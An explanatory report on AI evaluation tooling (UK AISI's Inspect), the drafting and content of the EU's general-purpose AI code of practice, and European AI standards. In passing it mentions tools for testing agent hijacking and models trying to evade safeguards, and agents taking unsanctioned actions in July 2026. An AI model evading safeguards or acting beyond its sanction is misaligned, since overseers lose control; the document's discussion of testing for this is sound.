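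Suppose a pharmacist wants to know whether a model notices dangerous doses in prescriptions. She collects 100 prescriptions, half of them with a dangerous dose, and saves them as a table with one column for the prescription and one for the correct label, SAFE or UNSAFE. The core of the evaluation then takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
@task
def dose_check():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("prescriptions.csv"),
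        solver=[
            system_message("End your answer with SAFE or UNSAFE."),
            generate(),
        ],
        scorer=match(),
    )
```

The solver gives the model an instruction and prompts it for an answer. The scorer, `match()`, compares the end of that answer with the correct label. Inspect runs the model on all the prescriptions, calculates the accuracy and its standard error, and logs every answer. To test another model, the pharmacist changes only the model's name in the command that starts the run. The evaluation stays the same, so any difference in scores is less likely to come from the set-up.

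This example contains a mistake that is easy to miss. "UNSAFE" ends with "SAFE", so the scorer would accept "UNSAFE" as a correct answer for a safe prescription. A model that called every prescription unsafe should score 50%, but would score 100%. The pharmacist would notice the problem if she read some of the answers in the log, and could fix it by changing the second label to "DANGEROUS".

More complicated evaluations have the same structure. For an AI agent, the solver can include tools and let the model take many steps inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code. For long answers, the scorer can be a second language model that marks them against written instructions, though the international joint tests showed why people need to check these marks.

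UK AISI has released more software around Inspect. ControlArena, released in October 2025, helps researchers test whether safeguards work against a model that tries to get round them. Inspect Scout helps them analyse transcripts, and optstop saves money by ending a test where the estimate is already precise and continuing where it is uncertain. In June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, and with it made parts of the research systems behind its own evaluations freely available. These tools don't solve the problem of access, however, because outside researchers usually have to pay to use closed models and get them only with their normal filters.

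Other evaluators have adopted Inspect. METR, for example, switched to it from its own testing software, Vivaria. A shared framework makes it easier for organisations to exchange tasks and repeat each other's tests.

### From a public collection to an official test

In November 2024 UK AISI opened Inspect Evals, a public collection that started with dozens of evaluations. AISI runs it with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Outside researchers have contributed through GitHub by submitting code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before accepting them.

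Automated tests check that the code runs, and the collection's maintainers review it and ask for corrections. Many submissions are new versions of benchmarks already described in a paper. For these, the contributor runs the new version on a model from the paper and compares the scores. A large difference suggests a mistake in the new code or a set-up that the paper did not fully explain. This review is good at finding technical faults but less good at showing whether a benchmark measures the right thing, which the maintainers can judge only from the paper and its reception.

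The best-documented outside contribution to official testing is AgentDojo, a framework for testing agent hijacking that researchers at ETH Zurich published without a contract from any of the government institutes. CAISI adapted it to work with Inspect for its own tests, and the international network took tasks from it for the joint exercise on agents. This use in official tests is stronger evidence of influence than a citation.

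No published UK AISI result appears to credit an evaluation that an outsider first submitted to Inspect Evals. The institute may have found some of these evaluations useful internally, but it has good reason to rely on private tasks for its most important results, because developers may train their models on anything in a public collection. An outsider with a new test of a dangerous capability must therefore choose between publishing it, so that others can check and use it, and offering it to the institute in confidence, in which case the public may never learn whether it changed a result.

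## How the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted

Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so outside researchers had more control over it than over any of the British or American guidelines. The European AI Office appointed the 13 experts in 2024. They considered comments from companies, academics, civil society and governments, and the European Commission published their final text on 10 July 2025.

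### Why the AI Act calls for a code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, but it gives little detail on how. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) traces this to the negotiations, in which lawmakers added general-purpose AI late and left the rules rather vague. Technical standards usually supply such details in EU law, but the standards organisations could not have finished them before the duties began to apply in August 2025. Lawmakers therefore provided for a code of practice, which was due by 2 May 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

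Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that signatories get no presumption of conformity, the stronger legal protection that comes with a harmonised standard.

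The benefits of signing are mostly practical. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code. Other providers have to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can opt out of a chapter but then loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers. It can also withdraw its signature at any time. In either case, its duties under the Act continue.

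### Thirteen experts and three drafts

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited organisations and experts to take part in drafting the code. A public consultation, open until 18 September, received about 430 responses. On 30 September, nearly 1,000 participants met online for the first plenary, the assembly of everyone admitted to the process. According to the European Commission, the final number of participants was more than 1,400, from industry, academia, civil society, copyright holders and member states.

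The Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the criteria as expertise, experience, independence, and geographical and gender diversity. The experts led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three risk groups. They and their six vice-chairs, nine of the 13 experts, wrote the safety and security chapter, which applies to a small number of companies.

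| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, open for comments until 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline, which the drafters missed |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission confirms that the code is adequate |

In each round, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the working groups met to discuss the draft, and participants could comment during the meeting or in writing within two weeks. The chairs also held separate workshops with model providers and reported to the plenary and to the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the organisers invited a balanced selection of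 participants to speak in the working groups, while the others could vote in online polls.

The chairs had little time to consider what they received. The European Commission counted 354 written submissions on the first draft. The second draft came out five weeks after the first, and participants spent part of that time writing their comments. Over the whole process, the experts received more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. Participants could comment in three rounds, so they had no comparable opportunity to respond to changes made after March 2025.

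The Commission and the AI Board then had to decide whether the code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Metaverse Law, a law firm, dates the Commission's favourable opinion to 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply.

### The transparency and copyright chapters

Two of the three chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter contains a form for the documentation that the Act requires.

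Signatories of the copyright chapter promise to have a copyright policy and to collect only works they can lawfully access. Their crawlers (programs that gather text and images from websites) must respect notices that reserve rights. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, also mentions safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright and a contact point where copyright holders can complain.

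### From safety framework to release decision

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if the computation used to train it exceeds a threshold. The first of the chapter's ten commitments is to write a safety and security framework, in which the company explains how it will assess risks, who is responsible, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework, and must review the framework at least once a year.

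Before releasing a model, the company has to complete a full assessment, which starts with identifying risks. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur.

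The company then analyses each risk by testing the model and gathering other evidence, such as incident reports, expert interviews and forecasts. The tests must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour. The company uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate", so two companies could describe the same risk in ways that are hard to compare.

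Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable levels of capability in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it completes a certain simulated cyberattack in 50% of attempts. Its new model succeeds in 40%. In an example from UK AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, an attacker who used four times as many tokens as the company's testers would succeed in about 51% of attempts (40 + 2 × 5.4), so a ten-point margin would be slightly too small.

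If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead, and if necessary hold back or withdraw the model. Suitable safeguards include filtering dangerous training data, training the model to refuse some requests and releasing it first to vetted users. The company must also protect the model against theft. This protection must at least withstand a group roughly equal to ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. The duty to protect against theft does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

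Providers set their own capability levels and decide whether their own risks are acceptable. The AI Office can question those decisions, but *Regulating AI Agents* is right that the code leaves providers considerable discretion. The chairs defended the result in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calling the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world while acknowledging difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

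### What the code offers outside evaluators

Signatories must usually have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions, which apply if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or if the signatory can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators count as independent if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and are free to reach their own conclusions. A government institute such as UK AISI appears to qualify.

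The first exception could be quite broad. A company can use a model released before the chapter was published as the safe point of comparison, even if that model hasn't gone through the code's full assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The second exception depends on how many qualified evaluators are available, and few organisations have both the skills and the secure facilities for this work. A company that uses either exception must justify it to the AI Office.

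After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get the model's written reasoning where it exists. Signatories do not have to offer this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. They choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

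A company that signs the code may not sue these evaluators or cut off their access in retaliation for their testing or what they publish, provided that they respect users' data, do not endanger the public and follow the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. The company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except where disclosure would do exceptional harm. This provision does not protect researchers outside the company's programme.

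### Reports to the AI Office

Before a release, the company sends the AI Office a model report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would change. The report must contain the results of relevant evaluations, at least five randomly chosen examples from each, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The Office can ask for more examples. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only its model's best behaviour, but if a behaviour occurs independently in 1% of runs, five examples would include it only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99^5).

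The company must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines the report's reasoning. It needs to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside researchers therefore see much less than the AI Office.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which begin when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

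| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. A near miss does not trigger the reporting deadlines, but the company must consider it in its risk assessments. UK AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' unsanctioned actions in July 2026, so a similar event at a signatory might not have required a report within days.

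### How the text changed between drafts

The requirement for outside testing became more precise and gained exceptions. The Decoder quotes an early draft under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The drafters defined independence in the final text and specified the access evaluators should get, which makes it harder to present a token test as an outside evaluation. But a company can now release a model without any outside test if it meets one of the two exceptions.

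The first draft listed six risks: the four that are now compulsory, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft the experts had cut the main list to four and moved discrimination to a group of risks that companies could consider. In the final version companies must examine risks to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, but can conclude that a model poses no systemic risk of that kind. Automated AI research remains as a possible cause of loss of control.

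The drafters also simplified the chapter. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version had ten. By the third draft, the drafters had already dropped the performance indicators from the second. Some of the reduction in commitments came from merging them, so the drafters removed less than the drop from 16 to ten suggests.

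### Whose comments made a difference

The 13 experts clearly influenced the code, since they wrote it. The evidence that other participants influenced it is much weaker. The chairs stated that they had used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. However, the drafts show what changed but seldom who prompted the change, and the Commission does not appear to have published a list of requests with the reasons for accepting or rejecting each.

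The shorter list of commitments suits companies that want fewer detailed requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code. That is plausible for the process as a whole, but it does not show that a company's submission led to a particular change. The experts also had their own reasons to simplify a text they had to finish within months.

In March 2024, before the drafting started, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues called for a legal and technical "safe harbour" for AI researchers. The code's protection of evaluators from retaliation closely resembles this proposal, but without a record of the chairs' reasons, the similarity doesn't establish that they drew on it. A clearer case of outside influence is RAND's report on protecting model weights, which the final chapter names as an example of guidance that companies can refer to when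 describing their security.

METR tried out the code's wording by writing a framework for an imaginary developer. An earlier version followed the code's third draft, and *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) drew mainly on the final safety and security chapter. Companies can use it as a model, but it is not known to have changed the code.

When the experts finished, they made several requests to the Commission. They asked for regular reviews of the code, perhaps every two years, and the AI Office has promised to review it at least that often. They also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which now exists. The experts may have helped bring about both, but others supported similar measures.

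Two other requests have had less success. The chairs wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit, which had about 40 in 2026. They also asked the Commission to keep the systemic-risk duties focused on the most advanced models, because they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and expected hundreds of models to pass the computation threshold within a few years. The Commission still uses the original threshold.

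### Did model providers have privileged access?

Model providers could take part in the plenary and working groups like other participants, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first was three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the experts used both that workshop and the public consultation to write the draft. Other participants had sent written answers by then, but had not had a comparable discussion with the chairs.

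Critics saw this as an unfair advantage for large American companies. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a June 2025 article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024), the European Commission argued that the code is addressed mainly to providers and that the Act gives them a role in drawing it up. The AI Office also promised to share minutes with all plenary participants. Before the last round of meetings, the Commission announced that the chairs also planned to invite civil-society organisations, and companies that build on other firms' models, to discussions.

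Providers know things the drafters needed to learn, such as how long an evaluation takes or whether a security measure would work in their data centres. But the Commission only partly answered the complaint. The minutes were "high-level", and the workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A civil-society group could learn that providers disliked a measure without learning which company had objected or what evidence it had offered. The Office could have published the companies' main requests and still protected trade secrets.

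### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Meta made the opposite complaint, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. Khayat reports in *AI Act* that on 18 July 2025 the company announced its categorical refusal to sign.

The European Commission describes the code as guidance that helps providers meet existing duties, and denies that it creates or extends any. In strictly legal terms this is right, because a company can decline to sign and meet those duties in another way.

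Meta's objection is stronger on the details. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The Act also requires model evaluations, but its main provisions do not require outside evaluators or forbid retaliation against them. The code's measures are reasonable ways to carry out the Act's general duties, though a company could argue that others would work as well. The Commission suggests that providers that have not signed the code compare their own measures with it, so it has become the reference point even for them.

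The two complaints are compatible. Companies may have weakened some provisions during the drafting and still have disliked others in the final text.

### Who signed, and how the AI Office uses the code

*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. The Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear, but this would not explain a fall, and no public explanation is known. xAI had still signed only one chapter, and Meta had signed none. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose models CAISI tested, were also absent from the list.

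For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matched the code just before that date. The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from these requests that the Office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. He represents providers in dealings with the Office, so he has seen its approach first-hand, but he also sells services to companies that need to comply.

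In a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, signatories discuss how to apply the code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. The Office explained that risk assessments can include information on how people use a released model. It also discussed clauses on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that posed by models already available. A company could use such a clause to accept a risk because a competitor's model already poses it. The Office said companies could do this only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Without that limit, one careless release could lower the standard for every other company.

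Such interpretations can matter as much as the original wording. Researchers and civil-society groups could comment on the drafts, but only signatories and the Office take part in the taskforce. Outsiders can read the Office's report of a meeting afterwards.

The European Commission has also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the code's commitment on who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. Under the code, a large company can meet this commitment by, for example, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The study interprets the commitment's wording using the usual methods of EU law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. The study does not change the code, but a company that follows the checklist will find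 it easier to defend its arrangements.

### The Commission's guidelines for providers

In July 2025, after a public consultation in April and May, the Commission published separate guidelines to help companies work out whether the rules apply to them, which the code does not cover. The guidelines cover when a model counts as general-purpose, when it poses systemic risk, and who its provider is. Commission staff wrote the guidelines, which have no signatories, whereas independent experts wrote the code.

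The third question is difficult when one company modifies another's model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats the second company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, the limit is 2.1 × 10^24. A hospital that adapts such a model to its own records would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would not become a provider. The rule is easy to apply, but it can miss modifications that remove a model's safeguards, which sometimes takes only a small amount of training.

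Outsiders could influence the guidelines only by answering the consultation. The Commission decided on the text, whereas the code had chairs who could put a researcher's proposal into a draft.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

Another voluntary code, drafted later, deals with AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has required chatbots to identify themselves and professional users of AI to label deepfakes. Providers must also mark generated images, sound and text so that software can detect them, though some systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* notes that the code covers the marking and labelling duties, which fall partly on businesses that only use AI. As with the earlier code, the Commission also adopted guidelines interpreting the rules, on 20 July 2026 according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

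Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by early August. That is over eight times as many as the Commission listed for the general-purpose code. The difference is weak evidence of which code companies prefer, because media companies, advertisers and software firms can all have labelling duties, while few companies develop general-purpose models. Outside researchers can also check compliance with the labelling code more easily, because they can test a published image for a detectable mark without asking its maker for access.

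## How European technical standards for AI are written

The codes of practice cover general-purpose models and the labelling of AI-generated content. The harmonised standards for high-risk systems come from two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation). Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and six others outside the EU.

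CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. Its first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management systems, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and records a company uses to ensure that its AI systems comply with the law. The draft was called prEN 18286.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Commission sent its first standardisation request for AI on 22 May 2023, setting out the standards it needed. The AI Act became law more than a year later, so the Commission had to issue an amended request in 2025.

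The quality management project was approved in October 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A JTC 21 working group then spent about a year on the draft, which went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025. During a public enquiry, national standards bodies circulate a draft for comment and vote on it, as the law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* (2025).

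CMS gives 27 December as the end of the enquiry, and Leon Smith gives January 2026. The dates may differ because national bodies need time to combine the comments they receive. The German standards body DIN (2026) listed a public enquiry on the same text as open until 20 April 2026. Comments submitted that late could probably affect only Germany's position in the second vote.

The formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Larger countries' votes count for more, and a qualified majority is enough, so one country can't block a standard. Members must then adopt the approved text nationally without changes.

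The Commission assesses the finished standard before citing it. According to its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, AI Office staff, supported by the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's science service), check whether the standard meets the request and gives the protection the Act requires. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. To catch problems early, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, and seven are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21.

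Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the last two dates in the table.

| Date | Step for EN 18286 | Effect on the presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | First standardisation request | None, but a standard needs a request to become harmonised |
| October 2024 | Approval of the project | None |
| October 2025 | Start of the public enquiry | None, and the text can still change |
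| 11 June 2026 | Close of the formal approval vote | None |
| 12 July 2026 | Adoption by CEN and CENELEC | None, though companies can start using the text |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the Official Journal takes effect | The presumption applies to what the standard covers |

EN 18286 is no longer a draft. The European Parliament or a member state can still lodge a formal objection, after which the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

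### What the presumption is worth so far

EN 18286 deals with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. Its legal effect is much narrower than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything". A company that follows it still has to show by other means that its product meets other requirements, such as those on human oversight and cybersecurity, until the Commission cites standards for those too.

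The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for the AI system itself. Article 17, which places a duty on the company, falls outside that range. Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, an authority is unlikely to reject the standard as evidence of compliance with Article 17. But a court that read the request's wording strictly could accept it as good evidence without applying the presumption.

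The presumption will matter more for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, than for most other high-risk systems outside regulated products. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most of those other systems, including those for recruitment and education, assess their own compliance. A provider of a biometric system may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to the requirements for the system. Otherwise it has to pay an independent assessment body. Applying EN 18286 alone does not remove that cost, because the standard covers the company's quality management rather than the requirements for the system.

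No provider has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. For now, the standard mainly helps companies prepare.

### Turning a legal duty into an audit

Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for monitoring their systems after sale and for reporting serious incidents. This requirement is hard to audit as written, because a company could call almost any document a procedure.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has separate sections on monitoring, serious incidents and nonconformities, and defines the terms an auditor needs. A nonconformity is the "non-fulfilment of a requirement". A corrective action eliminates the cause of a nonconformity and prevents a recurrence. A complaint is a statement that an AI system breaks the applicable rules or has caused or is causing harm.

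Suppose a school uses software to mark essays, and a teacher writes to the provider that it gives lower marks to pupils who learned the language late. This counts as a complaint even if the teacher has no proof and never mentions the AI Act. An auditor can take it from the provider's files and follow it through the system:

- Did the provider record the complaint, and who was responsible for it?
- Did that person decide whether there was a nonconformity, and give reasons?
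- If there was one, did the provider remove the cause or only change the pupils' marks?
- If it was a serious incident, did the provider report it in time?

For the last question, the auditor can compare the date the provider learned of a serious incident with the date it reported the incident, because the Act normally allows at most 15 days between them. The auditor can work for the provider, since the draft also counts internal audits. According to Leon Smith, an assessor also checks whether procedures keep the quality system adequate and effective, and assesses planned changes to it.

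This kind of audit can show that a company deals with complaints properly. It can't show that the software marks essays fairly.

### Why discrimination is harder to standardise than length

A standard for AI systems that read medical scans has to specify whose scans the provider must test on and when to test again. Such a system's error rate can be low in one hospital and high in another with older scanners or different patients, and it can change after an update. By contrast, a playground standard can limit the width of a gap so that no child's head gets stuck, because two inspectors with the same gauge will get the same result and the gap will be just as wide next year.

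For fundamental rights, experts also have to agree on what to measure. Take a recruitment system that assesses 100 men, 50 of them qualified for the job, and 100 women, 40 of them qualified. In both groups, it selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the others:

men selected = 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 45

women selected = 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 38

The system makes errors at the same rate for both sexes, so it would pass a standard that required equal error rates. But it selects 45% of the men and 38% of the women, so it would fail a standard that required equal selection rates. Better measurement cannot settle which standard is right, because that depends on equality law and on why fewer of the women counted as qualified, and a technical committee has no special authority on either question.

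EN 18286 mostly avoids this choice by setting requirements for how the provider works. CMS notes that the draft defines quality in terms of legal compliance and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas quality standards usually aim at customer satisfaction. One annex describes how to consult interested parties and estimate the effects on the people concerned, but it is "informative", meaning it gives guidance and sets no requirements. Requiring a process is a reasonable way to cover very different products, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the provider unless other standards set limits.

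### The other standards in preparation

EN 18286 was the first standard for the AI Act to be published, and no other is known to have reached citation.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, Slovenian edition dated July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | Draft, Slovenian edition dated July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Working draft in October 2025 |
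| TR 18347 | How the standards fit together | Technical report in preparation |

The entries for the first two come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026). According to CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the technical report will give no presumption of conformity. The Commission's request also covers data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment.

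The risk management standard, prEN 18228, may be the most important gap. The draft of EN 18286 refers readers to an annex of prEN 18228 for more on fundamental rights. But prEN 18228 was still at an early stage when the enquiry on EN 18286 began, so people commenting on EN 18286 could not know exactly what prEN 18228 would contain.

### The delays and the new dates

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. Work on EN 18286 did not start until 17 months after the Commission's first request, and the law was still changing for much of that time. The experts then had to reach broad agreement on a subject with few established methods.

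In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The measures also cut the number of stages before publication. According to CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

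The criticism of using a small group has some merit, because such a group works faster partly by hearing fewer objections. Limiting it to people already active on the committee also favours organisations that could afford to send someone earlier. But the full committee had not finished these drafts in time, and companies were waiting for them. EN 18286 still went through a formal approval vote after the enquiry.

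The EU also postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that delays in producing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI that serves as a safety component in products under other EU laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

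Standards are voluntary, so the EU could in theory have kept the original dates. Large companies with compliance departments might have coped, but small ones would have had to work out for themselves what a regulator would accept. The delay postpones protection for the people these systems assess. In some cases they lose more than 16 months of it because, according to Mondaq, a system already in service before the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

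The new timetable looks achievable for the drafts circulating in mid-2026. The Slovenian edition of prEN 18286 was dated 1 January 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect nine and a half months later. At the same pace, citations of the cybersecurity and logging standards would take effect in April 2027, more than seven months before the first deadline. Drafts that started later would have less time, and the duties will apply on the fixed dates even if some standards are missing.

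### Common specifications as a fallback

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write technical rules itself, called common specifications. It may adopt them if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss its deadline, or produce standards that do not match the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. It may not do so if it has already cited a suitable standard or expects to cite one within a reasonable period.

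Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as cited standards. A company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the corresponding specifications.

The Commission is not known to have adopted any common specifications for the AI Act, although the first standards were late enough to raise the question of whether it should. Specifications would have a democratic advantage, since the Commission answers to Parliament and publishes its legal acts for free. But its officials would need detailed knowledge of many industries, and companies might have to change their procedures twice if a standard followed soon after.

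### How a researcher takes part

A researcher can't simply join JTC 21. Access runs through a national standards body or a European association that works with the committee.

| Route | What the researcher can do | Influence on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the public enquiry | Propose changes to a draft through a national standards body | Indirect, through the national position |
| National committee | Help decide on the country's comments | Helps determine the national vote |
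| Appointed expert | Write and negotiate text in a working group, after nomination by a national body | None as an individual |
| Liaison organisation | Attend meetings and comment on behalf of an association | None |

Responding to the enquiry takes the least time, but the standard's main structure is already in place by then. National committees offer earlier access. In Luxembourg, for example, ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) advertises "privileged access" to the work of JTC 21 through the country's national committee. An expert who joined the EN 18286 project at its start would have had to stay about 20 months to see the final vote. The finished standard does not list its individual authors, so academics get little career credit for the work.

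The cost of reading draft standards and helping to write them depends on the country. Germany's DIN sold CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18286* (2025) from €149.80, while the Greek standards body posted the text online. Some national bodies also charge for a committee seat, and experts or their employers usually pay for the working time. StandICT, an EU-funded programme, gives grants to standardisation experts. Its entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of its fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as convenor, the person who leads the drafting.

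### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of JTC 21. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 55% represented companies or consultancies. The group also counted 23 academics (16%) and 13 people from civil society (9%).

Companies will always supply many of the experts, because they build the systems and will have to follow the standards. A headcount also doesn't show who wrote which passage or how countries voted. The figures for consultants are even harder to interpret, since a consultant may work for a client the rest of the committee doesn't know about.

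No public list is available to check the count against. The Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of the working group on quality management. The Commission replied that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. This is strange, since its officials attend the meetings and its decision gives the resulting standards legal effect. The Observatory wants the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, with published affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

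The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defends the system partly by pointing out that transparency is part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which binds all participants and is recalled at the start of meetings. CEN and CENELEC have also declared their "full commitment" to inclusive standards. Under the request, they must report to the Commission every six months on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part.

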